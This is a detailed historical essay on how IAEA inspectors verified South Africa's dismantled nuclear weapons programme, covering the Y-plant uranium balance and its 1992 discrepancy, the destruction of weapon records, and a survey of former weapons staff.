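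The team started with the HEU that had left the Y-plant. The AEC had turned some of it into metal, made some into fuel for the SAFARI-1 reactor and blended some with less enriched uranium for the Koeberg power station. The amounts the Y-plant had recorded sending to these uses matched what the AEC had used and what was left. This showed that no HEU had gone missing after it was recorded, but could not show whether all of it had been recorded.

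### The uranium-235 balance

To answer that, the team calculated a balance for the Y-plant over its fifteen years of operation:

uranium-235 in the feed = uranium-235 in the products + uranium-235 in the tails + losses

Each quantity is the mass of uranium in a stream multiplied by its assay, the measured share of uranium-235. Losses include uranium that stuck to the equipment or reacted with it.

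The IAEA did not publish its figures, but Cochran (1994) worked out a similar balance in *Highly Enriched Uranium Production for South African Nuclear Weapons*. Cochran, who worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, used assays that the AEC had made public and a tails mass of 370,643 kilograms from sources he did not name. To check that mass, he used the AEC's published uncertainty in its HEU calculation to derive a tails mass of about 367,000 kilograms, which is close to the figure from his sources.

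He set aside about 37,000 kilograms of tails that he attributed to two start-up periods, when the plant was filling with uranium and produced tails but no product. The rest of his balance looks like this:

| Stream | Uranium (kg) | Share of uranium-235 | Uranium-235 (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed (natural uranium) | 337,047 | 0.711% | 2,396 |
| Tails | 333,644 | 0.456% | 1,521 |
| All enriched products | 3,404 | about 26% on average | 875 |

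These figures are estimates, not the plant's own records, but they show why the HEU total was hard to check. Most of the uranium-235 that entered the plant stayed in the tails, spread thinly through hundreds of tonnes of material. The HEU figure is calculated by subtracting the large amount of uranium-235 in the tails from the large amount that entered the plant, so a small relative error in the tails produces a large one in the HEU.

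If the true average assay of the tails was 0.446% and not 0.456%, a difference of only 0.01 percentage points, the 370,643 kilograms of tails would contain 37 kilograms less uranium-235 than the books showed. That is about one and a half times the IAEA's significant quantity of 25 kilograms. The missing uranium-235 would have left the plant in some other form, possibly as undeclared HEU.

The actual uncertainty was seven times larger. The AEC gave the average assay as 0.456%, with a standard deviation of 0.071 percentage points, or about 263 kilograms of uranium-235. For 95% confidence the margin doubles to 526 kilograms, the figure the AEC published. Cochran's best estimate for the HEU available for weapons was 758 kilograms of uranium-235, so based on the material balance alone, the true figure could have been anything from about 230 to almost 1,300 kilograms.

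The AEC weighed and sampled its HEU with methods that met the safeguards standards of the time, but it measured its tails badly because it regarded depleted uranium as nearly worthless and had no formal programme for measuring it. The tails were stored in some 600 cylinders. Their assay had varied between 0.2% and 0.6% over the years, and operators had typically filled each cylinder in five or six layers, so a sample from the top might be a poor guide to the assay at the bottom. The plant's managers had also disliked stopping production to drain equipment for a stocktaking, and they lacked suitable instruments for measuring the uranium inside the equipment. The team considered the AEC's yearly figures for missing uranium too uncertain to use.

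### The discrepancy of 1992

In September 1992 the IAEA reported an "apparent discrepancy" in the uranium balance at the Y-plant and another at the Z-plant, but gave no amounts. It suggested that the accounting system might be the cause and concluded that it had found no evidence that the declared inventory was incomplete. Von Baeckmann and his colleagues later explained that the direction of the discrepancies was worrying because it could mean that uranium-235 was missing from the inventory.

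The amount missing can only be inferred. In 1993, responding to press reports, the AEC disclosed that its uncertainty of 526 kilograms was more than five times the actual discrepancy. Cochran concluded that the discrepancy was below 105 kilograms, and probably above 88, because otherwise the AEC would have claimed a factor of six. The lower limit relies on a guess about how the AEC would have worded its statement, and Cochran acknowledged that the real figure might be smaller. If his range was right, the discrepancy was about four significant quantities.

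The AEC attributed the gap to uncertainty in the tails, which could easily account for it. The whole discrepancy disappears if the tails' true average assay was about 0.48%, which is well within the AEC's margin of error. But Cochran pointed out that a better measurement of the tails might just as well have increased the discrepancy as reduced it. The balance therefore gave no good reason either to accuse South Africa of hiding uranium or to clear it.

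The inspectors were still investigating the discrepancy when de Klerk disclosed the weapons. Two of them were at Pelindaba asking about it on the day of his speech, and von Baeckmann and his colleagues write, without explaining further, that this was no coincidence. Perricos recalls in the PNNL history that if de Klerk had not spoken, the IAEA would have had to raise the matter itself, because nobody makes that much HEU just to fuel one research reactor.

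Between the two reports, team members visited South Africa four more times and rechecked the records of particular production runs and shutdowns. According to von Baeckmann and colleagues, the records of HEU recovered after the plant had closed reduced the discrepancy most. When an enrichment plant stops, its pipes and vessels still hold uranium that the operators have recorded as feed but not yet as product. If inspectors miss what is recovered during the clean-up, that uranium-235 appears to be lost. The quantities were considerable. *Highly Enriched Uranium Inventories in South Africa* (Albright, 2015) describes how the AEC drained HEU with an average enrichment of 28% from the Y-plant after shutdown and blended it into reactor fuel. The AEC also supplied technical reports on chemical losses specific to the plant's construction materials and unusual mixture of gases.

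The Z-plant took longer to check because the IAEA gave lower priority to a plant that made only reactor fuel. When the team compared the plant's operating logs with its accounts, it found that for one period the logs showed much more uranium-235 going into the tails. The accountants had entered standard values instead of measured ones. Samples from the tails cylinders confirmed that the logs were right, and the correction removed most of the discrepancy. This shows that South African accounts could understate the uranium-235 in the tails in the way the AEC had suggested, though it does not prove that the same thing had happened at the Y-plant.

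### How much the plant could have made

The IAEA wanted a check that depended less on the tails. How much separating an enrichment plant can do in a day is limited by how many of its units are running and how well they work. Inspectors can add up these daily limits to estimate the most HEU the plant could have made. If that is much more than the state has declared, the difference needs explaining.

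The team reconstructed the Y-plant's operation day by day from logs showing which separating modules were available, how fast uranium flowed in, and the assays of the feed, product and tails. The inspectors went through many thousands of records and did the sums with hand calculators. They paid particular attention to periods when output changed, such as a suspension of enriched uranium production between August 1979 and July 1981 and the months in 1986 when the plant made fuel for Koeberg. Electricity bills can help show whether a supposedly idle plant was running, because enrichment uses a great deal of power, but the AEC had consumption figures only from 1980 onwards.

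Albright later estimated that the Y-plant produced about 990 kilograms of HEU with an average enrichment of 68%, which would contain roughly 670 kilograms of uranium-235. Cochran's balance gives nearly 800 kilograms of uranium-235 in all the HEU the plant made, or about 700 after subtracting the discrepancy, so the two estimates agree within his margin of error. They are not fully independent, since both rest on figures from South Africa, but Cochran worked mainly from the tails and Albright from information about the HEU itself.

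In September 1993 the IAEA announced that, allowing for the usual uncertainties, it was "reasonable to conclude" that the amount of uranium-235 leaving the Y-plant was consistent with the amount fed in. The agency also found it "reasonable to conclude" that the amount of HEU the plant could have made was consistent with the amount declared.

This careful wording falls short of proof. It means that the inspectors compared several kinds of evidence and that any remaining disagreement was no bigger than old and imperfect measurements would be likely to produce. The IAEA did not state how much HEU could still be missing without changing this conclusion. It also did not publish the size of the original discrepancy or of what was left of it. South Africa kept its total stock of HEU secret, arguing that all of it was in one place and that revealing the amount would not help non-proliferation. Cochran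 was unconvinced, since everybody already knew that the store held at least six bombs' worth.

The two checks together still support the verdict more strongly than the balance could alone, because they are vulnerable to different mistakes. Poor sampling of the tails distorts the balance but has much less effect on an estimate based on running time and power. To hide a bomb's worth of HEU from both checks, the AEC would have had to alter the product accounts and also falsify years of daily logs to make the plant look less productive, without contradicting the electricity figures or the transfer papers.

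Someone determined enough might have tried to forge the records, so the team checked whether they were genuine. South Africa would not let the originals leave the country, but it allowed the inspectors to take samples. The FBI and agencies in other countries examined the ink and paper, and all arrived at the right dates. The inspector in charge of the enrichment work had expected this result. He had spent long enough with the logs to recognise the habits of the people who kept them, and he did not think anyone could fake those habits.

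### Access and its limits

These checks were possible only because the AEC had kept its records for longer than the five years a safeguards agreement requires. Many dated from the mid-1970s, and the IAEA commented in 1992 that they had "fortunately" survived. They survived because the AEC had run the plants as an industrial operation and sent its balances to its management board along with the financial audits, not because anyone had saved them for the inspectors.

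The South African authorities also let the inspectors go almost anywhere. Perricos obtained a letter promising access at any time, to any place. He considered this the most important condition, and said inspectors can accept more gaps in the evidence when a state is open with them. The hosts struggled to get the inspectors to the Kalahari site because the air force had the wrong coordinates and had to fly around looking for it.

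But South Africa was not always candid with inspectors, even when it gave them access. When the team visited Vastrap in 1992, Armscor's shed still stood over the test shaft, and a large concrete ramp hid the opening. The team's hosts said the air force used the building for storage and as a workshop. Kelley describes the ramp as a stand for draining engine oil, part of a story that the building was a garage. The team took samples and reported no evidence of nuclear testing at the site. This carefully worded finding was true, because South Africa had never carried out a nuclear test there, but the team had not discovered the shaft.

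In 1993, before the weapons visits began, the two sides agreed not to discuss the programme's foreign suppliers or the aircraft and missiles meant to carry the weapons. The ban on discussing suppliers also covered documents and computer codes. The aircraft and missiles were excluded because questions about them might have revealed South Africa's conventional military strength soon after a costly war in Angola. Kelley thought the restrictions were reasonable and wrote that they did not prevent a successful outcome. People sometimes ignored them in private conversation.

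Secrecy about suppliers affected the uranium account more than the later ban on asking about delivery systems, which hardly affected it. In 1992 the AEC declined to name the foreign suppliers of natural, depleted and low-enriched uranium that it had bought outside safeguards, and it withheld the shipping papers. The Y-plant had used some of the natural uranium as feed until 1979. The team therefore could not check the AEC's records of how much uranium arrived against the suppliers' records. If the AEC had understated the feed, the plant could have produced undeclared HEU and the account would still have balanced.

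Imported low-enriched uranium was a bigger concern, because a plant fed with partly enriched uranium can produce far more HEU for the same effort. Cochran cites a trade press report that South Africa bought 60 tonnes of such uranium from China. That amount would have contained about 1,700 kilograms of uranium-235, twice as much as all the products in his balance. The IAEA team had a good test for this that did not depend on the AEC's honesty. It analysed samples for signs that the AEC had used imported low-enriched uranium as feed and found none.

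Another gap concerned natural and depleted uranium inside the weapons programme. The AEC and Armscor had used both in experimental devices but kept no record of the amounts sent there, because they thought of them as ordinary metal. The IAEA could check what Armscor had sent back at the end, but not what it had received. It concluded that nothing suggested "substantial amounts" were unaccounted for, which is weaker than its finding on HEU. This gap matters little because it would take about five and a half tonnes of average tails to supply 25 kilograms of uranium-235, and anyone who had them would still need an enrichment plant to extract it.

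The HEU that went to Armscor was much better documented. Armscor had processed some for the weapons and some for SAFARI-1 fuel, and the IAEA traced both back to the AEC. Albright puts the weapons programme's share at about 478 kilograms, of which about 88 became scrap for recycling and about 6 were lost. The IAEA evidently allowed for ordinary losses when it reported that all of the HEU had come back. Six kilograms is just over 1% of the programme's share and well below a significant quantity.

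Inspectors could also have missed HEU that never passed through the Y-plant. The AEC had worked on gas centrifuges, another way of enriching uranium. In 1992 the completeness team saw rotors, test stands and a hall intended for 48 machines, all of which the AEC said had been abandoned the year before. A year later the weapons team visited the Somchem explosives factory, where its hosts filled time with a publicity film. It showed fibre tubes being wound for missiles, a technique also used to make centrifuges. The inspectors asked to visit the workshop. The managers left the room, came back with a foreign ministry official and refused, because centrifuges were outside the scope of the visit.

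The IAEA reported in 1993 that South Africa had arranged access to every facility the team asked to see. Kelley also wrote in 2023 that South Africa had granted all requests, although in 2020 he had described the refusal at Somchem. His detailed account is more convincing than the general statements, and the official version may not have counted a request that both sides could treat as outside the inspection's scope. There is no sign that South Africa ever made HEU with centrifuges. Still, the conclusion that it had no HEU beyond the declared stock depends on the Y-plant having been the only source. The inspectors relied on visits and assurances to establish that, which are weaker evidence than a material balance.

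### The flash of September 1979

On 22 September 1979 an American Vela satellite, designed to detect nuclear explosions, recorded a double flash of light over the South Atlantic, the pattern produced by a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere. Many people suspected South Africa, which was thought to be close to having a bomb. The US government closed the case in 1980 with an expert report that treated the signal as a random event, and it has not changed its official position.

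Inspectors asked about the flash several times in 1993. Each time, Stumpf and other senior officials gave almost the same answer, that "at no time did South Africa use information from any nuclear test" in its weapons programme. Kelley thought the answer was scripted. In private, officials went further and denied that South Africa had carried out a test. The public answer would have been true even if South Africa had helped another country with one.

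The uranium records offer a way to test part of this. An exploding bomb consumes or scatters its HEU, so a South African test would have left some HEU unaccounted for. South Africa also had very little HEU at the time. The Y-plant produced its first in January 1978, output stayed low for about ten months, and production stopped in August 1979. Kelley blames contaminated feed, which clogged the tiny holes in the separating units, while Cochran describes a chemical reaction between the two gases in the plant. According to the IAEA's chronology, the AEC had enough HEU for its first device only in the second half of 1979 and completed that device in November. The device still existed ten years later, when South Africa took it apart. A September test would therefore have needed a second core when there was barely enough HEU for one.

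The argument is good, but its dates are not certain. Cochran, relying on a 1993 talk by Stumpf, writes that there was enough HEU for the first device by the end of 1978 and that a second device received its HEU in 1979. If so, the shortage was less severe. Electricity figures might have settled how hard the plant was running, but they begin only in 1980. The overall balance isn't much use either, because its uncertainty over the life of the plant is 526 kilograms, too large to show the loss of one core in 1979. The evidence against a South African bomb is the plant's production history up to September 1979, which supports little more than Kelley's judgement that South Africa "probably" lacked the HEU.

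Accounting for South Africa's uranium could not rule out a test by another country. According to Kelley, experts generally believe that Israel carried out a nuclear test that day, and he cites underwater sound recordings that contradict the official American finding. Stumpf pointed out to the inspectors that Israel's weapons almost certainly used plutonium. An Israeli plutonium device would have used no uranium from the Y-plant, even if South Africa had provided ports and ships for the test, as some evidence from a court case suggests. Dieter Gerhardt, a South African naval officer convicted of spying for the Soviet Union, claimed in 1994 that the flash came from a joint Israeli and South African test, but he had heard this only through unofficial channels. The inspectors could hardly pursue his claim, because they had agreed to leave alone the subject of cooperation with a foreign supplier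 of nuclear expertise.

### Waste drums and the finding of 2010

The accounting continued after the 1993 verdict. Years of enrichment had left uranium in filters, scrap and cleaning residues, which the AEC had put into thousands of drums on a hill at Pelindaba. The enrichment of the contents varied. To estimate how much uranium the drums held, inspectors needed a random sample. This occasionally meant reaching the last drum in the last row, and Perricos remembers cobras and pythons among the drums.

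Measuring the HEU in the waste took much longer than the investigation itself, and some of the work went on until 2012. Albright reports that the measurements raised the declared stock by a relatively small amount, so the original declaration was, strictly speaking, incomplete. But finding HEU in waste is reassuring in one respect, because it accounts for uranium-235 that went into the plant and did not come out in the product. Kelley calls the waste an accounting problem, not a sign that the weapons programme might return.

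Suspicion lasted for a while outside the IAEA. The ANC had distrusted de Klerk's announcement, and ISIS found that it was still asking questions in 1994. Some people wondered whether South Africa had sent HEU to another country. A History News Network summary reports that no evidence of deception has emerged since majority rule began. This is some evidence that there was none, because the new government had access to the old one's officials and no obvious reason to protect their secrets.

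In September 2002, South Africa accepted an additional protocol based on a model text that the IAEA had introduced in 1997, partly because of what its inspectors had learned in Iraq, North Korea and South Africa. The protocol gave inspectors a legal right to some of the access that the government had previously granted by standing invitation, so a later government could not withdraw that access simply by deciding to be less open.

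It also made the broader conclusion possible. Each year the IAEA reviews the countries that have both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an additional protocol in force. Its statement for 2010 listed 58 of these countries where it had found no sign of diverted declared material or of undeclared material or activities. The Belfer Center notes that South Africa was on the list for the first time, nineteen years after it signed its safeguards agreement.

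The IAEA still based its conclusion on an absence of warning signs, as it had in 1992. But by 2010 inspectors had been looking for almost two decades, had wider rights and a better account of the waste, and were dealing with a government that had not built the bombs. Each finding covers only one year, so the IAEA has to reach it again annually.

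## The destruction of the records

Inspectors could check South Africa's uranium because the AEC had kept the records of its enrichment plants. But South Africa destroyed most of the papers on the weapons themselves before anyone outside the country could ask for them. De Klerk ordered the destruction on 17 March 1993, and according to the IAEA chronology it was complete on 23 March. He announced the programme to Parliament the next day.

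The word "complete" overstated how much had been destroyed. Elsewhere in the same report, the IAEA wrote that South Africa had destroyed "most of the classified documents" by 23 March and that the job was "nearly completed" when the agency's team arrived a month later. De Klerk's assurance to Parliament that all the design information had been destroyed was therefore slightly premature.

The dismantling procedures of 1990 already provided for getting rid of design information, and the last of the bomb uranium left Circle in September 1991, so it is also odd that so much paper was left to destroy. Drawings could have leaked in 1991 as easily as in 1993, but by March 1993 the programme was about to become public. Publicity would make the papers more attractive to foreign buyers, but also to Parliament, the press and the ANC, and the timing of the order is consistent with fear of either group.

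Accounts often say that staff destroyed about 12,000 documents. The clearest source for this number is South African History Online, a public history website, which calls it an estimate. The inspectors published no count. Kelley mentions only "thousands of pages", ranging from technical drawings to government policy. Twelve thousand documents would normally contain far more pages than that, unless most were single sheets. If staff destroyed them all in the week of the order, they averaged about 1,700 a day, which would have left little time to list them. The estimate may be right, but nobody can check it without such a list.

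### What survived

The engineers at Circle got the task because they had the weapons and most of the hardware. Kelley reports that they concentrated on mechanical work and paid little or no attention to computers and computer codes. They also spent little time on the records of the AEC, the only main participant outside Armscor's control, although the AEC had produced the original design and developed computer programs for it in the 1970s. The search was therefore weakest at the AEC, where the scientific knowledge originated, and computer code is among the easiest records to copy.

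The handling of research papers on more advanced weapons was another weak point. According to Kelley, officials judged these papers not to be sensitive because the work had produced no results or had not been used in a finished weapon. That is a reasonable way to identify papers describing South Africa's own bombs, but a poor way to judge which papers might help somebody else, who could learn a lot from unfinished work and its mistakes.

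Staff rewrote some technical papers without the classified parts, to preserve the knowledge for commercial use. The safety of this depended on who did the editing, and the Advena sales brochure, which included a drawing from weapons research, suggests that the editors were not very strict.

Circle also kept a manufacturing file for each device. Kelley writes that these files covered dates of manufacture, departures from the specification, maintenance and destruction. Armscor kept them so that outsiders such as the IAEA would have tangible evidence that the programme had existed. The files were probably less complete than Kelley suggests, since the inspectors found no dismantling record for the 1979 device.

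One group of papers simply vanished. Kelley reports that all the documentation of South Africa's gas centrifuge programme later disappeared.

More of the policy papers survived. Historians can now read Carter's memorandum, General Geldenhuys's plan for taking the weapons out of their vaults and de Klerk's written order of February 1990. The South African History Archive's *Nuclear Weapons History*, part of its freedom-of-information collection, has sections for the Department of Defence, the Department of Foreign Affairs and Armscor. Historians have also cited papers from Armscor's archive in Pretoria. These papers probably survived because several departments held copies and the engineers at Circle could not reach every copy. They record who decided what and when, so they would be of little use to anyone building a bomb.

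### The same papers as danger and as evidence

Destroying Armscor's manufacturing files was a hard choice because it would remove both a danger and evidence. An inspector needs such files to match a damaged part to a device and to check how many devices there were. Someone starting a new programme would want the same files because they show how the previous team built its bombs and what went wrong.

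The destruction of records is harder to verify than the dismantling of weapon parts, because inspectors could still weigh the uranium after Armscor had melted the parts. After someone destroys a drawing, an outsider has only a promise that nobody copied it. A numbered register of documents, with a signed certificate for each one destroyed, would let an inspector notice a missing number but would not reveal a photocopy.

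The IAEA favoured destruction. Its team asked South Africa to keep the remaining archive for three months, in case inspectors needed anything clarified, and then to destroy it too. Questions about the programme lasted much longer. The IAEA had not yet settled the Z-plant's uranium balance when it published this advice in September 1993, and it sent a special mission back to the weapons sites in 2004. But those later questions were mostly about uranium and machines, and the team had already compared the log books with the surviving parts. South Africa was also about to change governments, and the IAEA could not simply take the designs to Vienna, where most of its staff had no right to see them.

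Kelley's first lesson, however, is that evidence should not be destroyed too early. His South African example is the weapons rather than the papers. He writes that because Armscor had taken the weapons apart before the IAEA arrived, the inspectors depended on "circumstantial secondary data". The papers would have been an important part of that data, so losing them made the problem worse.

In Iraq, the inspectors created the same problem for themselves. They destroyed equipment and then stopped keeping track of the remains, which disappeared. Kelley recalls the inspectors' embarrassment when they asked the Iraqis about a building the inspectors had blown up. The Iraqis replied that the inspectors must have known what it was if they blew it up.

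One compromise, suggested by Libya's case, is for a state that already has nuclear weapons to keep another country's weapon drawings as evidence, which doesn't add to the number of countries that know how to build a bomb. When Libya gave up its nuclear programme in 2003, it had a set of drawings for a nuclear weapon. The IAEA's director general at first wanted inspectors to destroy them in Libya, but he then accepted that they were important legal evidence and agreed that a state with nuclear weapons should take them for assessment. According to Kelley, everyone agreed that the IAEA's security was too poor to store them there. The inspectors still could not tell whether the Libyans had kept copies.

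South Africa would have found it hard in 1993 to let another country hold the papers. The obvious choice was the United States, which had imposed sanctions on South Africa and gone back on an agreement to supply fuel for SAFARI-1. The papers might also have named the foreign suppliers that South African officials were determined to protect.

A sealed archive inside South Africa would have avoided that objection. Inspectors used a similar method in Iraq in 2003, when they searched the computers of trading companies. They made two identical copies of each hard drive, took one away and left the other with the Iraqis under an IAEA seal. They calculated a digital fingerprint that would change if anyone altered a single bit. The IAEA was already sealing vaults of uranium at Pelindaba and could have sealed boxes of paper records there too.

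But a seal can only show that someone has opened a box. A later South African government could have broken it and taken the drawings, and that is what a government afraid of its successor would most want to prevent. Kelley reports a similar loss in Iraq, where an FBI team found the sealed drives after the American invasion toppled the government, asked the IAEA what they were and never returned them.

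### The case against the destruction

Critics argue that the destruction also protected officials and kept the incoming government uninformed. The best evidence is *The Destruction of Records*, a chapter in the final report of the Truth and Reconciliation Commission, South Africa's inquiry into human rights abuses under apartheid. It describes how the state destroyed sensitive papers on a huge scale between 1990 and 1994. The headquarters of the National Intelligence Service alone destroyed about 44 tons of paper and microfilm in six to eight months of 1993. The commission found that the destruction was meant to "deny a new government access to apartheid secrets", and that the Cabinet had explicitly approved it by 1993.

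Late that year, de Klerk's office asked government lawyers whether his government could keep certain records after the 1994 election. One reason given in a draft of the request was to "keep this information out of the hands of future co-governors". The lawyers said the records had to stay with the state.

Officials told the Truth and Reconciliation Commission that they had acted legally and had only wanted to protect intelligence sources and the state's legitimate security interests. They relied on government legal opinions that the law on archives did not apply to sensitive papers. The commission replied that the destruction had gone far beyond protecting those interests.

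The finding does not directly cover the nuclear papers, because the commission did not examine the nuclear programme and left state-owned companies, probably including Armscor, out of its investigation. A government can also reasonably argue that weapon drawings are too dangerous to keep, an argument that hardly applies to police files on detainees. Still, the same government gave the order to destroy the nuclear papers during the wider destruction, less than three months before the Cabinet approved general guidelines for destroying sensitive records.

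The archivist Verne Harris, in an article for ZNetwork, had no doubt that the nuclear papers were part of the wider destruction of records. He reported that officials told researchers who asked about the programme that the key questions already had answers, that further disclosure would undermine South Africa's commitment to non-proliferation, and that most of the documents no longer existed. Harris rejected all three claims. He considered several questions open, including when the government decided to build weapons, whether foreign governments knew about the technology South Africa was getting abroad, and whether fear of a black government with a nuclear arsenal influenced the decision to dismantle. He wanted the government to give a full account of the destruction and list the papers that survived. He returned to the subject in 2004 with Sello Hatang and Peter Liberman in *Unveiling South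 Africa's Nuclear Past*.

The officials' non-proliferation argument is strong for weapon drawings but weak for most of the other records. Harris accepted that technical weapons information should stay secret and that the state should take great care with the names of scientists and suppliers. He quoted David Albright's warning that South Africa still had "information terrorists would be drawn to". Harris proposed sorting the papers and releasing the harmless ones. He thought this might even improve security, because American officials reviewing old papers for release had found sensitive technical information that was poorly protected. But such a review takes time, and de Klerk gave his order a week before his speech.

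The ANC, which would win the election a year later, wanted to know much more. Green Left's *ANC demands full truth on nuclear weapons* quotes its demand for the official report on the dismantling and an account of "every gram" of weapon-grade uranium. It also called de Klerk's claim that South Africa had received no outside help "laughable". ANC structures had called in 1992 for a halt to the destruction of state records, but the Truth and Reconciliation Commission found that the ANC's leaders never raised the matter in the negotiations over the transition.

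Outside researchers had the same difficulty. When ISIS tried to explain in 1994 why South Africa had built the bombs, it could only report what the scientists, engineers and politicians told it. They all claimed that the weapons were never meant for military use. Without the planning papers, ISIS could not easily test this claim.

The government had good reason to expect suspicion. Official guidelines on disposing of sensitive documents, which the Truth and Reconciliation Commission reprinted, warned that gaps in the records would lead people to "negative deductions". The guidelines advised officials to take special care not to destroy papers that could disprove false accusations.

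One such accusation came in October 1995. South African History Online's *A book claims that SA's Nuclear weapons programme has continued since 1993* describes a book alleging that South Africa had made 24 nuclear devices instead of six and had moved some of them to Israel. Nelson Mandela, then president, rejected the allegation. The uranium accounts are stronger evidence against it than any surviving weapons document. Twenty-four devices like the original six would have needed more than three times the HEU that the weapons programme received and, by Albright's estimate, far more than the Y-plant ever made.

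### The trunks of 1997

South Africa also had a chemical and biological weapons programme, and no international inspectors verified its end. In 1997 the country's new intelligence agency came across several trunks of classified papers about the programme, along with papers on apparent hit squads. Brigadier Wouter Basson, the programme's former head, had stored them at a former colleague's premises. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission reports that other officials also apparently removed state records in the early 1990s as "insurance policies".

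The trunks exposed a serious security failure. Secret papers on chemical and biological weapons had been in private hands, and the agency found them only during routine work. The find was also lucky for investigators, because the agency and the commission used the papers as a basis for their inquiry into the programme. The commission would have known much less if Basson had destroyed them.

Someone could have taken nuclear papers in the same way. The IAEA team visited factories and test sites but not private houses. The official guidelines assumed that people outside the government already had copies of some documents it was considering destroying.

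### The IAEA's own files

The inspectors' notes and photographs from 1993 could have made up for some of what South Africa destroyed. The IAEA kept all of them in Vienna. The United Nations and the United States had largely directed the inspections in Iraq, and the agency wanted to run the South African ones alone, so it gave its member states only summary conclusions. Kelley once sent the American ambassador in Vienna a short note saying the visits were going well. The US mission returned it and told him there was to be no correspondence on the subject.

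This secrecy meant that nobody else had a full set of the files when the IAEA lost them, which Kelley's 2023 report dates to the late 1990s. Some of the files turned up in 2008. The 2023 report says only that they were found and shredded, whereas his 2020 report says a file clerk destroyed them in 2009, before anyone could save them. The 2020 account is more detailed and probably the better one.

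Police forensic laboratories keep information about their cases for decades, and Kelley argues that disarmament inspectors should do the same. All the inspectors who went to South Africa have retired, and many have died. Historians now depend on short official reports and a few people's memories, above all Kelley's. He says that he alone examined many of the technical details he describes. His memory is not perfect. His 2020 report dates de Klerk's speech to 24 March in the text and 23 March in the timeline, a mistake that is easy to correct from the public record. But when he and the officials disagree about how carefully Armscor disposed of its hardware and papers, nobody can check the inspectors' notes.

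## What happened to the people who built the weapons

De Klerk's government could destroy Armscor's drawings, but the people who had made them still knew much of what was in them. For ten years after his speech, there was almost no public information about where they had gone. The best evidence is the University of Pretoria's *Proliferation Risk Assessment of Former Nuclear Explosives/Weapons Program Personnel* (2007), which reports Andre Buys's 2004 survey. Buys wanted to know how likely former staff were to sell their knowledge abroad, but his results also help show for how long South Africa could have called the same team back.

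Buys knew the people he was writing to. He had joined the AEC as a research engineer in 1971 and managed the Circle plant from 1981 until 1987. This probably helped him find them and persuade them to reply, but it also meant that their former boss was asking them about grudges and foreign job offers. He promised confidentiality, though he had numbered the questionnaires and only he had the list matching numbers to names.

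### How the survey worked

Buys estimated that about 400 people worked directly on the explosives and weapons between 1970 and 1993. He counted only the AEC division that designed the first device and the staff of Circle and Advena. *Why South Africa Gave Up the Bomb* (Foreign Affairs, 1993) gives a total of about 1,000 for the whole programme, which probably includes many enrichment and support workers whom Buys left out.

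He had the names of 295 of the 400, and contact details for 272. Fourteen e-mails bounced, so 258 questionnaires reached someone, and 125 people (48%) had replied by the end of June 2004. He excluded the seven who had joined the AEC division after its weapons work ended and used the other 118 responses.

People had decided for themselves whether to reply, so Buys treated his 118 answers as if they were a random sample of only 59. If p is the share of people who gave a particular answer, his margin of error is:

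margin = 2 × √(p × (1 − p) / 59)

This gives 13 percentage points for an answer that half the respondents gave and about 5 points for one that 3% gave. The adjustment allows for more random variation, but it can't correct for a bias in who replied. If people with something to hide threw the form away, the results would look too reassuring however many others sent theirs back. Buys could compare the respondents with his full list only by sex. Men made up 81% of the list and 87% of those who replied. That difference is small enough to be due to chance, but it is little evidence of whether the angriest people took part.

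### How they left

Most of the staff kept their jobs for a while after de Klerk stopped the programme in 1989. Armscor needed them to take the weapons apart and then hoped to keep them busy with commercial work. The first large layoffs came in 1991 and the last in 1993, which Buys gives as the year Advena closed.

In all, 38% of the respondents were retrenched, the South African term for being made redundant. Another 31% transferred to other jobs within the AEC or the state arms group, 27% resigned and a few retired. The 38% figure understates the share of staff who lost their jobs at the end, because many of the other respondents had left during the 1980s. Sixty-four respondents were on the staff in 1989 and three more joined later. About 45 of those 67, or roughly two-thirds, were then retrenched.

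Their severance terms were ordinary. Armscor paid a week's salary for each completed year of service. By the last layoffs, Denel was paying two weeks' salary for each year, up to six months' salary. The average respondent had spent seven and a half years in the programme, so a typical payment was 7 weeks' salary under Armscor's terms and 14 under Denel's. Those who became unemployed took a median of six months to find work, and four of the 31 were still looking after four years. Almost half of the retrenched staff thought their package was unfair. About 16% received retraining, some of it from an estate agency.

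It was a bad time to look for an engineering job. The state arms group cut its workforce from about 26,000 in 1989 to 15,000. The AEC shrank from 8,200 people to 2,900, according to the US Defense Intelligence Agency's *South Africa: Nuclear Program in Turmoil* (1994), an intelligence message based partly on South African press reports. Of the weapons staff in the survey, 44% earned less immediately after leaving and 22% earned more.

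Buys let respondents tick more than one statement about how they felt when the programme ended. About two-thirds felt a sense of loss and had found it hard to go back to "ordinary" work, half were glad it had ended, and only 6% said it had been just a job. Because the first two groups add up to 117%, at least 17% of respondents must have both missed the work and been glad it ended.

A smaller group, 13.7%, thought South Africa should have remained a nuclear weapons state. If that share holds for all 400, that is about 55 people. Holding this opinion in 2004 is very different from volunteering to build new weapons, and Buys did not ask whether people would return if a government restarted the programme. But the number who missed the work suggests a future government might not have found recruitment very difficult.

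Ten people, or 8.5%, said they had left with a grudge. Buys also combined several answers into a satisfaction index, which rated 71% of the retrenched staff "very dissatisfied". But the index halves a person's score for a fall in income, halves it again for an unfair package and reduces it further for each month without work, so someone who lost a job was likely to score badly whatever they felt. The question about grudges was more direct, though some people may have been reluctant to admit one to their former manager.

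### What they still knew

About 26% of the respondents said they had unique or specialised skills that the end of the programme had made obsolete. Among 400 people that would be about 100, or somewhere between 60 and 150 with the margin of error. The number with sensitive knowledge may be higher, because Buys asked about obsolete skills. An engineer whose weapons experience was still useful in an arms factory would have had to answer no.

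Armscor and the AEC also divided the knowledge among many people. Staff learned only what they needed for their own work, and half of the respondents had spent less than six years in the programme. In the AEC division, 19% of respondents had trained as physicists and about 6% as electrical or electronic engineers. At Circle and Advena, 4% had trained as physicists and 25% as electrical or electronic engineers. These figures support Kelley's account of a weapons plant full of engineers who knew little physics, although Circle evidently had a few physicists.

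This split began when the weapons work moved to Armscor. Of the 34 respondents who came from the AEC division, 16 transferred to Circle in 1981. Most of the division's staff stayed and moved into civilian reactor development. By the time Armscor began dismantling the weapons in 1990, many of the people who had done the original physics had not worked on weapons for a decade, though they had stayed in the nuclear field.

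Buys ranked engineers as the most knowledgeable staff, followed by scientists and then technicians. That order makes sense if the worry is that someone will sell a design, but a government that wanted to make weapons again would need its technicians just as much. *Nuclear-Related Trade and Cooperation Developments, February 1994-May 1994* (1994), a digest of news reports in the Nonproliferation Review, reports that Advena imported fairly simple machine tools so that Western intelligence agencies would not notice, and that expert machinists then worked out how to make complicated shapes on them. A third of the survey's respondents had technical college diplomas and no degree, and they may have held some of the programme's least replaceable skills.

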